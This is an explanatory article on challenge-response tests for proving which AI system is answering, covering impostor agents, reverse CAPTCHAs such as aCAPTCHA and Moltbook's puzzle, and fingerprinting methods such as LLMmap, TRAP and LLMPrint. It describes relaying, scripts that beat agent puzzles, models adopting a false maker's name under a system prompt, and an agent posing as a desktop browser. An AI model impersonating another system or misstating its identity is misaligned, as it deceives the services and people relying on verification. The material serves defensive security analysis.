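# Challenge-response tests for proving which AI is answering

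## What does it mean to prove which AI is answering?

In a challenge-response test, a verifier sends a prover a fresh, unpredictable question and accepts the prover only if the answer is right. Banks and phone makers have long used such tests to check people and devices. AI agents, which are programs built on AI models, now shop, make bookings and fill in forms for people, and the businesses that deal with them want a similar check for AI systems.

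An online marketplace might receive a request to change the delivery address on an order, sent under the name of a well-known company's shopping assistant. The sender fills in that name, and any actor could send the same text, as *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out. Attackers do this in bulk. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because the senders were trying out stolen passwords. That operation produced about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that the security firm Cequence counted across five industries that week. Other attackers have used the names of web crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while searching sites for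 exposed credentials, according to *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026).

Some genuine agents also don't identify themselves. In September 2026, a telecom carrier began to see traffic from a newly launched personal agent that signed in, completed multi-factor authentication and reviewed bills while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

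### Four claims

The marketplace could ask its visitor to prove that it is an AI at all, that it runs a certain model M, that it belongs to a certain deployment D, or that it is one particular instance I. A model is a specific version of a set of trained weights (the numbers that training produces). A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a control loop. A deployment is a model together with its harness, its settings and the operator who offers it as a service or agent. An instance is one running copy of a deployment, with its own memory and history. Chan and colleagues define an instance slightly more narrowly, as one context window (the text a model has in view) and one user, or roughly a single chat session. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly distinguish the model, the configured agent and the running process, and warn that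 people who confuse them choose the wrong safeguards.

Suppose the company's assistant does run on M. A fraudster rents M through its developer's public interface, instructs it to use the company's name and tone, and sends it to the marketplace. The visitor is an AI and it runs M, but the company does not control it and will not take responsibility for what it does. A test that recognizes M with perfect accuracy would accept it. Suppose instead that the request comes from the company's own deployment, but from a copy that is working for another customer. The deployment is genuine, but the instance is wrong, so the parcel goes to the wrong address. The first claim can also be true when the second is false. A reseller who advertises M but serves something cheaper supplies an AI, but not M.

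Proving a narrow claim doesn't necessarily prove the broader ones either. One system can use several models under the same name, as Chan and colleagues note of ChatGPT, so a deployment can be genuine even if the model is not the expected one. An employee could even type the reply, in which case the deployment is genuine but no AI is answering. The verifier therefore has to decide which claim it needs proved. A customer who pays for M cares about the weights. A bank probably cares more about the operator, because it wants someone to hold responsible, and an investigator may need to find the specific instance that caused the damage.

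Even a perfect proof of an agent's identity doesn't establish who sent it or what that person allowed it to do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) lists this question of authority among the things a service should check, along with who runs the agent and which agent is asking.

### A login by signature

For people and devices, the strongest common check uses a cryptographic key. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency writes for federal services, set out the requirements. With a public-key signature the login runs as follows:

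1. At enrollment the prover's device generates a linked pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public key to the verifier, who stores it with the account.
2. At login the verifier generates a nonce, a random value for one use only, and sends it as the challenge. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different values.
3. The device applies the private key to the nonce and returns the result, a signature.
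4. The verifier uses the stored public key to check that the signature fits this nonce, and accepts the prover if it does.

Nobody can feasibly produce a passing signature without the private key, and the verifier never needs to see that key. A pass shows only that someone or something able to use the key was reachable in the few seconds between challenge and answer. Enrollment links the key to a name, so if the verifier stored the wrong party's key then, every later pass will identify that party by the wrong name. Loosemore similarly points out that a valid session is evidence that someone controls the account, but does not prove that a human performed the action. A pass proves even less about which AI is answering, because the program that signs the nonce does not have to call the model.

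The nonce is meant to prevent replay, in which an attacker presents a recorded answer again. Passwords are open to replay because the right answer never changes. With a random 64-bit nonce, an eavesdropper who has a million recorded logins has about one chance in 18 trillion that the next challenge matches one of them. A good challenge must also be hard to guess, and NIST's *Glossary* cautions that a nonce need not be unpredictable. A simple counter never repeats, but an attacker who can guess tomorrow's value may be able to get the genuine prover to sign it today.

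Relaying means passing a live challenge to someone who can answer it and returning that answer as one's own. Using a fresh challenge does not prevent this, because the relayed answer is also fresh. *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014) retells the standard illustration, a chess puzzle that Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays two grandmasters by post, with white against one and black against the other, and forwards each man's moves to his rival. She wins one game or draws both without knowing any chess. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio applied the idea to authentication in 1987, according to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), and the attack is also called mafia fraud.

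Signature logins can partly defend against relaying through what NIST calls channel binding. The device signs its answer together with an identifier of the encrypted connection it is using. If an impostor in the middle forwards that signature over a second connection, the identifiers differ and the check fails. This protects an honest key holder from being tricked, but it doesn't stop a key holder who willingly helps the impostor. When the test is a question for a popular model, an impostor can get that help by opening an account and buying the model's answers.

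### Tests of ability and tests of presence

Many visiting agents have no enrolled key, so designers of AI identity tests have borrowed from two older kinds of check that need none.

A CAPTCHA tests an ability that one class of respondent has and another lacks. Course notes from Rutgers University trace the idea to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista showed visitors distorted text to keep spammers' programs from submitting pages. In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formalized it in *CAPTCHA*. They define the success of a prover A over a test V as the probability that V accepts A, taken over the random choices of both. In a CAPTCHA, most humans have success above some high level β, and any program with success above a lower level η would amount to a solution to an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. The test's security therefore depends on that agreement. They observe that nobody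 can prove that no program will ever pass, since the human brain is in effect a program that does. They also assume that the attacker knows all of the test's code but not the random choices of each run. A test that draws its questions from a secret book does not qualify, because anyone who gets the book can pass without having the ability.

A CAPTCHA assumes that the gap in ability persists and that respondents answer unaided. Neither assumption has held up well. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) ran eight AI models as agents on ten types of puzzle. Four of the models read distorted text with 100% success. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% over all ten types, and the weakest averaged 9.4%. Success rates fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when the agent also had to show a plausible trail of clicks and drags, so some of the gap remained in June 2026, though it has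 probably narrowed with the newer models released since. Bots have also gotten human help for years through relays, forwarding puzzles to low-paid solvers and returning their answers.

Even a perfect CAPTCHA would only sort respondents into classes. It would accept any human, and a reversed version designed to let machines in would accept any machine with the required ability.

Biometric checks are meant to verify a particular individual. The verifier compares a measurement of a trait, such as a face or fingerprint, with a reference it recorded at enrollment. A liveness check also tests whether the enrolled subject is producing the evidence now. For example, an app may ask the user to turn their head in a random direction, which a printed photograph cannot do. NIST explains that the comparison alone is not enough because biometric traits are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face or lift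 a fingerprint from a glass. The check assumes that the trait belongs to one body and stays fairly stable, that a convincing copy is hard to make, and that nobody has tampered with the sensor.

The equivalent for AI is to record how a known model answers, put new questions to the unknown system, and compare. The recorded answers serve as the enrolled reference and the new questions as the liveness check. A public model's way of answering, like a face, is not secret.

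### False acceptance and false rejection

A signature either fits the nonce or does not. A biometric comparison yields a degree of similarity, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a match. Two errors follow from that choice. In a false acceptance the verifier accepts a claim that is false, and in a false rejection it turns away a claim that is true. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from an industry body for login standards, measure them in essence like this:

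- False accept rate = false claims accepted ÷ false claims tested
- False reject rate = true claims rejected ÷ true claims tested

A stricter threshold, or a requirement to pass several tests in a row, lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. Von Ahn and colleagues note that a program that passes a CAPTCHA 10% of the time will pass two in a row only 1% of the time. But a human who passes 90% of the time will pass two in a row only 81% of the time, so false rejections nearly double, from 10% to 19%.

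At the strictest level for components of login devices, the FIDO Alliance requires a false accept rate below 1 in 10,000 and a false reject rate below 5 in 100. The first figure covers only "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face or finger against someone else's record, and FIDO warns that it doesn't measure resistance to a dedicated attack. A separate measure, with a limit of 7%, covers impostors who use a mask or a fake finger. A test with these error rates would have admitted about 41 of the marketplace's 414,210 fake visits if the attackers had made no effort, and up to 29,000 if every one had used a decent fake. An accuracy figure for an AI identity test likewise means little unless one knows whether the impostors in the trial were trying to pass.

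### Why AI systems strain these tests

Keys can prove identity because their holders guard them, and biometrics can because a body is hard to copy and slow to change. AI systems have neither advantage by default.

A language model usually picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that an AI agent's behavior has no stable feature that could identify it as a fingerprint would. For open questions, the verifier therefore cannot rely on an answer key and has to compare patterns over many answers, which can lead it to accept the wrong model or reject the right one.

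Copying is a deeper difficulty. A model's weights are a file, and two exact copies behave the same way, so no question about their behavior can tell them apart. Keys are often files too. NIST treats a key as exportable unless protected hardware generates, stores and uses it, and some login systems deliberately copy keys between a person's devices. Chan and colleagues call it instance spoofing when an attacker attaches someone else's genuine ID to their own instances. Even without an attacker, agents can be hard to tell apart because many organizations share keys among them. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys (access codes for programs), and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. With a shared key, the verifier can at best identify which organization is calling.

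An operator can also swap the model or rewrite its instructions for every copy at once and without notice, whereas a face changes over years. Pogorelec's account of the telecom carrier's unnamed visitor gives an idea of the speed. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of the agent's traffic using it went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. That jump helped the carrier because it revealed a centrally managed fleet. But an equally sudden model update would leave a verifier with an outdated reference, and the mismatch alone would not show whether the operator had upgraded the model or an impostor had replaced it.

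The harness complicates this because it handles both the verifier's question and the model's reply. It can add instructions before the question, send the question to a different model, or edit the reply. Instructions can also change the test result: the right model may fail because its operator told it to write in a house style, or another model may pass because it was told how to answer. An outside verifier can therefore only test the deployment as a whole and infer which model it uses.

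When a customer asks whether a service really runs M, the suspect is the operator, who may save money by serving something else and who controls the harness that every challenge and answer passes through. In an ordinary login, by contrast, the suspect is an outsider, and the account holder wants the check to work.

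## Can a puzzle show that the respondent is an AI?

A reverse CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to admit AI systems and keep humans out. Few websites had any use for one until January 2026, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion forum modeled on Reddit where only AI agents may post and humans may watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete spread worldwide, but people soon questioned how much of the content was written by AI.

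### People posing as agents

Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's finding that people posing as bots had posted many of the viral comments on Moltbook. Built In's *Meet Moltbook, the Social Media Site Where AI Agents Run Wild* mentions that a Wired reporter also got onto the site. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found exposed credentials that let anyone post as any agent, and told the Associated Press that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents. Nagli's own agent had registered a million users.

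On January 31 one Moltbook account published 4,999 posts in a single minute, according to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026). In early February Moltbook began giving agents a puzzle to solve before publishing what they wrote. The puzzle is a short arithmetic problem about lobsters, with random capitals and stray punctuation breaking up the words. Moltbook suspends an agent that fails ten times.

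This puzzle turns away some real AI agents while letting in people and simple scripts. 10a Labs notes that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model and then post by script. The developers of *moltbook-verify*, a program that contains no language model, report that it passes about 70% of the time and that the puzzle mainly stops agents that run on small models.

Li looked for signs of human involvement without using a puzzle. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take twenty minutes, scores about 0.08, while someone who prompts an agent in bursts can push the score above 1. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which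 Li classes as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li classes as human-influenced. Accounts with irregular timing were also the first to return after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. But the timing classes did not correlate with promotional wording or with the owners' profiles, and a person who posts on a timer would look autonomous. Irregular timing also can't show whether a person typed a post or told an agent to write it.

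*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of Moltbook, limits its conclusions to text that reads as agent-like, because the researchers had not validated that the accounts were non-human. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) counted over 200,000 "human-verified" agents on the site by May, after Meta had bought it. An owner who vouches for an account is answerable for it, but that doesn't show that an AI writes its posts.

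### Puzzles that a script can solve

Independent developers had meanwhile published their own reverse CAPTCHAs, many of which rely on speed. Engel's *Clawptcha* includes tests such as reacting in under 100 milliseconds, when humans average about 250, or clicking within a millisecond of the five-second mark. Another common task is to compute a hash with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a fixed-length string of apparently random characters. A computer does this almost instantly, while a person with pencil and paper would need hours. *BOTCHA* requires five such hashes in half a second and by default adds three reasoning questions that its developers believe only language models can answer.

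These tests exclude unaided humans well enough. However, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *ACAPTCHA* that a ten-line script can do most of the tasks without any AI, so a pass shows only that the respondent is automated. The documentation of another puzzle library, *agentproof*, supports this. The library includes a function that solves both of its puzzle types. One type calls for a text on a set topic with an exact number of words, whose initial letters must add up to a given sum when converted to character codes. A sample answer in the documentation reads "security demands careful metrics metrics metrics metrics". The developers state that the library does not prove which model answered and is not immune to determined scripted attackers.

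*BOTCHA*'s reasoning questions are meant to distinguish an AI from an ordinary program. Its developers also distribute client software that solves challenges automatically, so a program that uses this software can pass at least the hashing part without any AI.

### Browser Use's sign-up test

Browser Use, a company that provides web browsing for AI agents, wanted to let agents open accounts without human help. In *Prove You Are a Robot*, Secilmis describes the puzzle the company built for this. The software picked a type of math problem, a set of numbers and a language at random. It spelled the numbers out in that language, then scattered symbols through the text and garbled the capitals and spacing. The agent had to answer before the challenge expired.

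In one example, the numbers were in Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at a combined 118 miles per hour, and a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until the trains meet. They meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird flies 116 × 100/118, or about 98.31 miles. The arithmetic is school-level, and the hard part for a human is reading the question.

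The puzzle was mainly aimed at scripts that collect free API keys in bulk, according to lukasec, a developer at the company, who wrote in the Hacker News discussion *Prove you are a robot* that a human using an agent was fine. Other participants' comments suggested that humans can pass the test and AIs can fail it. One participant worked through a version with Chinese numerals by hand, with a correction from an agent, and another remarked that perhaps 100 million people would read such a text as slightly jumbled math. One user's copy of Claude refused the task, and another user's Gemma model went into an endless loop. These are anecdotes, but they came from only a few dozen comments.

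One participant asked what would stop the people who used to write simple scripts from calling a language model a thousand times instead. Only the price of the calls would stop them, and a colleague of lukasec compared the puzzle to a proof that the visitor had used some computing power.

Browser Use retired the experiment in August 2026. A user now creates an API key and gives it to the agent, or the agent pays through x402, a scheme for automatic payments in cryptocurrency. Secilmis gives no reason for the change. *BOTCHA* similarly lets an agent pay a tenth of a cent to skip the puzzle. If the aim is to make bulk sign-ups expensive, a fee does so more directly than a puzzle, and the operator can raise it at will.

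### How aCAPTCHA works

aCAPTCHA, which Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most developed attempt to exclude humans and scripts with the same test. They write that none of the agent-only platforms checks its users, although Moltbook had introduced its puzzle some weeks earlier.

A remote verifier cannot look inside a respondent, so they define an agent by what it can be seen to do within a time limit, τ. Three abilities count, each scored 0 or 1. Action (x) means doing things in a given environment, such as sending web requests. Reasoning (r) means understanding unfamiliar text and drawing conclusions from it. Memory (s) means keeping information from one round to the next. The scores separate the classes as follows:

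| Respondent | Action | Reasoning | Memory | Why it should pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | 0 | 0 | 0 | Has every ability, but is too slow to use any of them within τ |
| Ordinary script | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cannot reason about new text |
| Program that only forwards text to a model | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | Takes no action of its own |
| Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | Has all three within τ |

Humans and agents differ only in speed under this scheme, so τ has to lie far above the time an AI needs and far below the time a human needs. A session then has three rounds:

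1. The verifier picks a case at random and sends a dense technical passage with one question. The respondent can answer from this passage alone.
2. A second passage refers to the first only indirectly, with phrases like "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", and may overturn the earlier conclusion. The respondent has to remember the first round to make sense of it.
3. A third passage draws on both earlier ones.

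After each round, the verifier compares the reply with a short stored answer and checks how long the reply took, minus an allowance for network delay. A wrong or late reply ends the session.

The passages are written to keep keyword searches from finding the answer. In a published example, a laboratory report names five enzymes with odd readings. Remarks scattered through the text explain away four of the readings, and an early note points to the wrong enzyme. The respondent has to identify the enzyme whose deviation persisted, which is PFK1.

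Xu and colleagues also give a proof of security, but it nearly restates its own assumption. They call the test secure if any respondent that lacks one of the three abilities passes with a probability of at most ε. The proof assumes that such a respondent can solve the underlying problem with a probability of at most ε, and passing the test means solving that problem. As with the original CAPTCHA, the security rests on an assumption, so researchers have to find out by experiment how small ε is.

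### What the trial measured

The prototype covers five fields, from biochemistry to financial markets, with four cases in each. Every case has three passages, each with three possible questions, which gives 5 × 4 × 3³ = 540 possible sessions. Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the verifier's web address and a plain description of the task. The agent's median time was 7.1 seconds a round, against a limit of 15.

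No human took the test. The researchers estimated a minimum human time from published averages for reading, reacting and typing, measured in tokens (word fragments of about three-quarters of a word):

Minimum time = passage length ÷ 5 tokens per second + 0.35 seconds + answer length ÷ 0.9 tokens per second

For the average passage of 682 tokens and an answer of 10 tokens, this comes to 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1, or about 148 seconds, which is about 21 times the agent's median. A simulation of 500 human attempts, with extra time for comprehension, gave a median of about 250 seconds.

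Xu and colleagues call the 148 seconds a strict lower bound, which is too strong. It applies to the average passage, and the same formula gives about 82 seconds for the shortest one, at 352 tokens. Many people also read faster than the average speed used in the formula. The formula assumes that a person reads every word and types a long answer, but someone looking for an enzyme's name would skim and then type four characters. Even so, reading the shortest passage within the 15-second limit would take more than 1,000 words a minute, with no time left to answer. The limit very probably excludes anyone who reads the whole passage, and probably most skimmers too, but only a trial with people could show how many get through. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a trial is needed.

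They didn't test any scripts either, and write that the design itself excludes them because a script cannot reason. That follows from their definition of a script, but it doesn't show how often a program without a language model would answer correctly. A program that guessed at random among the five enzymes would be right 20% of the time, and it would pass three rounds with five candidates each 0.8% of the time. A program with better heuristics might pass more often. Moltbook's puzzle was also meant to require a language model, and a program without one passed it most of the time, although aCAPTCHA's passages are far harder.

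The figure of 540 sessions also overstates the variety, because the prototype contains only 180 different questions (20 cases, three passages per case, three questions per passage). An impostor who had collected all 180 answers could replay the right one in any session. Xu and colleagues say that operators must retire a case once it has leaked, and suggest that verifiers could have a model write new cases for each session.

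At the 15-second limit, 18 of the 20 sessions (90%) were reported as passing, but a session counted as a pass if the agent's slowest round was within the limit, whether or not its answers were right. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, but the trial recorded only 47 because some sessions ended early on wrong answers. If every session recorded at least its first round, at most 13 can have reached the third, since those 13 would account for 39 rounds and the other seven for eight. At least seven sessions therefore failed before the third round. Only two sessions ran over time, so at least five of the seven must have ended on a wrong answer.

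That puts the false rejection rate for a real and capable agent at 35% or more, while the FIDO Alliance's strictest level for biometrics requires less than 5%. The true rate was probably higher, since an agent can also fail in the third round. If the agent had the same chance p of passing each round, the average number of rounds per session would be 1 + p + p². Setting this equal to 47/20 gives p ≈ 0.76 and about a 45% chance of passing all three rounds. The round count reported by Xu and colleagues therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the agent completes the protocol reliably.

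With only 20 sessions, the estimate is rough, and newer models would probably do better. Some of the failures may also have come from ambiguous questions, which even a careful reader can get wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote and answered the puzzles, so the trial can't show whether other models would read the questions the same way. The researchers list trials on several models among their contributions, but describe only this trial.

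### A person with an assistant

The hardest respondent to exclude is a person with an AI system at hand. Xu and colleagues argue that the time limit also handles this case. If the person does any of the work, they write, the person will be too slow to finish within the limit. If the AI does everything in time, an agent has taken the test, and the verifier is right to accept it.

The first half of this argument is untested. The human model covers reading a passage and typing an answer, and someone who copies the text into a chatbot does neither. If the chatbot answers at the agent's median speed, about eight of the 15 seconds remain for copying. That may be too little for most people, but a longer limit would give them more time. Xu and colleagues put the workable range at roughly 16 to 89 seconds, but they compared agents only with unaided humans. A one-minute limit, chosen to avoid turning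 away agents on slower models, would give someone with a chatbot ample time. The researchers expect the test to get stronger as AI gets faster while human reading speed stays the same. That is right for unaided humans, but someone using a chatbot would also get answers faster.

Passing the puzzle does show that an AI solved it, but the verifier may want to know more than that. On Moltbook, the question was who writes the posts, and a person can write a post and have a model solve only the puzzle. This amounts to a relay, and a stricter time limit doesn't prevent it, because the person need not be involved in solving the puzzle. In *BOTCHA*, an agent that passes even receives a link to give to its human, who can then enter the protected site in a browser. Critics of Browser Use on Hacker News made the same point about its API keys, which worked equally well for the agent and its owner.

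The line between scripts and agents is similarly hard to draw. Xu and colleagues fault the earlier puzzles because a simple program that forwards each challenge to a rented model would pass them all. Their own test is supposed to exclude such a program because the program cannot act. But the only action in the three rounds is sending web requests, which any program in contact with the verifier already does. They accept that a forwarding program with the missing parts added would pass, and they count that program as an agent. They also concede that the test cannot exclude a person with good enough tools. A pass therefore shows that the respondent had access to a capable AI during the session, but not that the respondent is an AI.

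### The same right answer from every model

A pass also reveals almost nothing about which AI answered. Each aCAPTCHA question has one right answer, and the designers aim for questions that any capable model will get right. Suppose two models each answer PFK1 correctly 95% of the time. A verifier who thought them equally likely will still think so after seeing a correct answer. If one model succeeds 95% of the time and the other 76%, a correct answer shifts the odds only to five to four in favor of the first. Response times might help a little, but they also depend on the provider's hardware and load. In the marketplace example, the fraudster could pass by renting the company's model or a competitor's.

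Xu and colleagues present the test as a complement to identity credentials, which an operator can give to a person, a script or an agent. The puzzle tests ability and needs no enrollment. Two agents with no prior contact could test each other, each writing a puzzle for the other to solve.

Combining a puzzle with a key check probably helps most on first contact, when a service has no record of the visitor and wants to turn away crude scripts. But using the two checks side by side doesn't show that the program holding the key also solved the puzzle, because it could have bought the answers. In practice, *BOTCHA* uses the checks for different purposes. Its developers have added registered keys and signed requests, so a registered agent that returns can prove its identity without solving another puzzle.

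## Can questions reveal which model is answering?

To tell capable models apart, the verifier needs questions that they answer differently, rather than puzzles that they all solve in the same way. The most obvious question is "What model are you?"

### Asking the model its name

The operator can choose the answer to this question in advance. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) found in *TRAP* that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo correctly named OpenAI as their maker. But when the researchers changed the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) to describe the model as Anthropic's Claude, both models took on the false identity. The fraudster in the marketplace example could do the same with one line of text.

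Models also misname themselves without any such instruction. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of the 27 models they tested gave a wrong identity. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, list 14 models that did so. SOLAR, from the Korean company Upstage, called itself GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B gave the name of Google's laboratory, DeepMind. Only a small share of the models in their tests correctly gave their own name or origin, and even those often gave just their model family. Only one, an early Mistral model, gave its exact version. A family name is little use to a customer who suspects that a reseller has replaced a large model with a small one from the same family.

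Gubri's and Pasquini's teams both suspect that models give wrong names because they were trained on text written by other models, often OpenAI's. Li and Zhuang's team compared the models' output patterns and concluded that the cause was hallucination (confident invention), not copying. Their comparison is good evidence that the confused models were not other companies' models under a new label. But a developer could still have trained a new model on another model's answers, so both explanations may be right. All these measurements date from 2024. Newer models may name themselves more reliably, but an operator can still tell them what to say.

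A wrong answer can still help identify a model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered "Phi". A verifier who has recorded how each model typically answers can tell the two apart without relying on either answer being true.

### How LLMmap recognizes a model

A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern in a system's answers or actions that distinguishes it from other systems. In active fingerprinting, the verifier chooses questions that reveal the pattern. Pasquini and colleagues took this idea, and the name LLMmap, from Nmap, a network scanner that identifies a computer's operating system by how the computer responds to unusual messages.

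A good question draws answers that differ greatly, on average, between two models but only slightly when the same model runs under different settings, such as another system prompt or more random sampling. Many natural questions fail one of these conditions. When Gubri and colleagues asked for a random string of four digits, three different models always answered 1234. Another model, Llama-2-13B-chat, always answered 4529 under its default system prompt, but 8273 under one for a marketing assistant.

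Pasquini's team started with about 50 candidate questions and searched for a small set that worked well together. Some questions concern the model itself, such as the date its training data ends, and even an invented date helps if the model invents it consistently. Others are harmful requests, since models word their refusals differently, or ethical questions, or sentences that mix several languages. The search settled on eight questions, which LLMmap uses as follows:

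1. The verifier sends the eight questions and collects the replies.
2. An embedding model converts each question and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A small neural network combines all of these into a single signature of 384 numbers. Its training brings signatures of the same model close together, even under different settings, and pushes those of different models apart.
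4. The verifier compares the signature with stored signatures of known models and names the nearest one.

A toy version can use three questions and one number for each reply. The first number measures how evasively the system answers "Who created you?", from 0 to 1. The second is the length of its answer to "Is climate change real?", as a fraction of 500 words. The third is the share of English in its reply to a greeting in French, English and Spanish. The verifier has stored signatures for models M, N and P, and now tests an unknown visitor:

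| System | Evasiveness | Length | English | Distance from visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| M | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| N | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For M this is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17, so M is the nearest match. LLMmap's original version works on the same principle but measures the angle between signatures instead of the distance. The 384 numbers in each of its signatures don't have readable meanings like the numbers in this example.

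The researchers tested LLMmap on simulated applications built on 42 models, using system prompts and settings that were not in its training. It named the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with only three, compared with 2.4% for a random guess. Accuracy was lowest, at around 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which LLMmap mostly confused with close relatives. One was Smaug, which another company had made by fine-tuning the Llama model (training it further on a smaller set of data). Sets of 30 everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence, also reached about 90%, so the questions don't have to be unusual.

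In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) tried to identify models with fewer questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward, to pick questions from a pool of 50. With the three questions the program chose, they identified the model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.89%). Three questions drawn at random from the same pool reached 82.22%, so the choice of questions mattered. However, the trial covered only nine small open models and varied the sampling settings but not the system prompt. That made it much easier than LLMmap's trial, and the result doesn't show that three questions would be enough to identify the model behind a customized service.

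### Naming a model and confirming a claim

LLMmap's 95.3% is its success rate at picking the right model from a closed list, which is assumed to contain that model. Suppose the toy visitor ran a fourth model with the signature (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its distance would be 0.58 from M, 0.64 from P and 0.69 from N, so a closed test would still identify it as M.

An open test is harder because it can also return "none of these", for example when the nearest signature is too far away or the two nearest are almost equally far. In LLMmap's open version, the user can add a new model's signature to the database without retraining the neural network. Accuracy was 91% for models the network had seen in training and 81% for models added later. A separate check for models missing from the database was right about 82% of the time.

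The marketplace and the customer from the earlier examples want to accept or reject the claim "this is M", not pick a name from a list. For that they need the false acceptance and false rejection rates at a chosen threshold. Accuracy on a closed list gives neither rate, partly because an impostor may run a model that isn't on the list.

### Questions made for one model

A verifier who only wants to confirm M can look for questions to which M alone gives a certain answer. Gubri and colleagues did this with TRAP, which requires access to the target model's weights. The owner picks a number, say 314, and writes a request for a random three-digit string. A program then adds apparently meaningless text to the request and adjusts that text over 1,500 steps until the target model answers 314. Other models should still answer more or less at random, so each has about one chance in 1,000 of answering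 314. With four digits, the chance falls to one in 10,000.

The added text must not reveal the answer. In one trial it contained the words "forty" and "seven" and the Roman numeral XIII, and a different model answered 4713. The researchers therefore excluded digits and hundreds of words related to numbers.

TRAP made 100 such questions for each of three small open models and collected ten answers to each question. With four-digit answers, the target models gave the expected number 95.2%, 100% and 97.0% of the time. In tests on other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the false acceptance rate was at most 0.2%. When a question worked on a target model, larger versions of that model never gave the expected number. Five-digit answers made accidental matches rarer, but two of the three target models then failed to give the expected number about a quarter of the time. The method still worked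 well under ordinary sampling settings, but some changes to the system prompt defeated it.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, a method for testing whether a suspect model descends from a given base model. It is meant to help owners find out whether someone has taken and modified their model. The program creates about 300 prompts, each tied to a random pair of words. It adjusts each prompt until the base model is slightly more likely to begin its reply with one word of the pair than the other. An unrelated model is unlikely to share many of these slight biases. The program also keeps all other first words improbable, so that further training is less likely to disturb the result.

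The verifier counts the prompts on which the suspect model shares the base model's preference. The threshold for a match is μ + zσ, where μ is the average agreement with the base model among models known to be unrelated to it, σ is the standard deviation of that agreement, and z sets how strict the test is. If unrelated models agreed with the base model on an average of 52% of prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points, then z = 3 would put the threshold at 61%, or 183 of 300 prompts.

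Hu's team tested LLMPrint on five base models and about 700 variants. Most variants had been trained further, and the rest were quantized, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. Using only text output, LLMPrint identified between 81% and 98% of each base model's variants and wrongly accepted at most 1.5% of the unrelated ones. For variants of Llama-3-8B with further training, it identified 94.4% with no false acceptances, while TRAP identified 59.6% and wrongly accepted half of the unrelated models. The variants that LLMPrint missed had often lost much of their general ability, so they no longer behaved much like the original.

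To get this robustness, a verifier who sees only text has to sample each of the 300 prompts about 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries. The robustness also means that a match can't confirm the exact model. An owner looking for stolen copies wants the fingerprint to survive fine-tuning and compression, but a customer who paid for the full model needs a test that fails when the service has compressed it. LLMPrint would probably accept the compressed version.

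### Questions that fit the service

Fixed questions look out of place in many real services. A medical or shopping assistant may refuse a question about its training data, and a long system prompt may change the answer. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (August 2026) ran LLMmap's questions through a filter that rejects off-topic requests, and it rejected 133 of 144. AdaptPrint instead has a second model write questions about the service's own subject, and the same filter rejected only 3 of 54.

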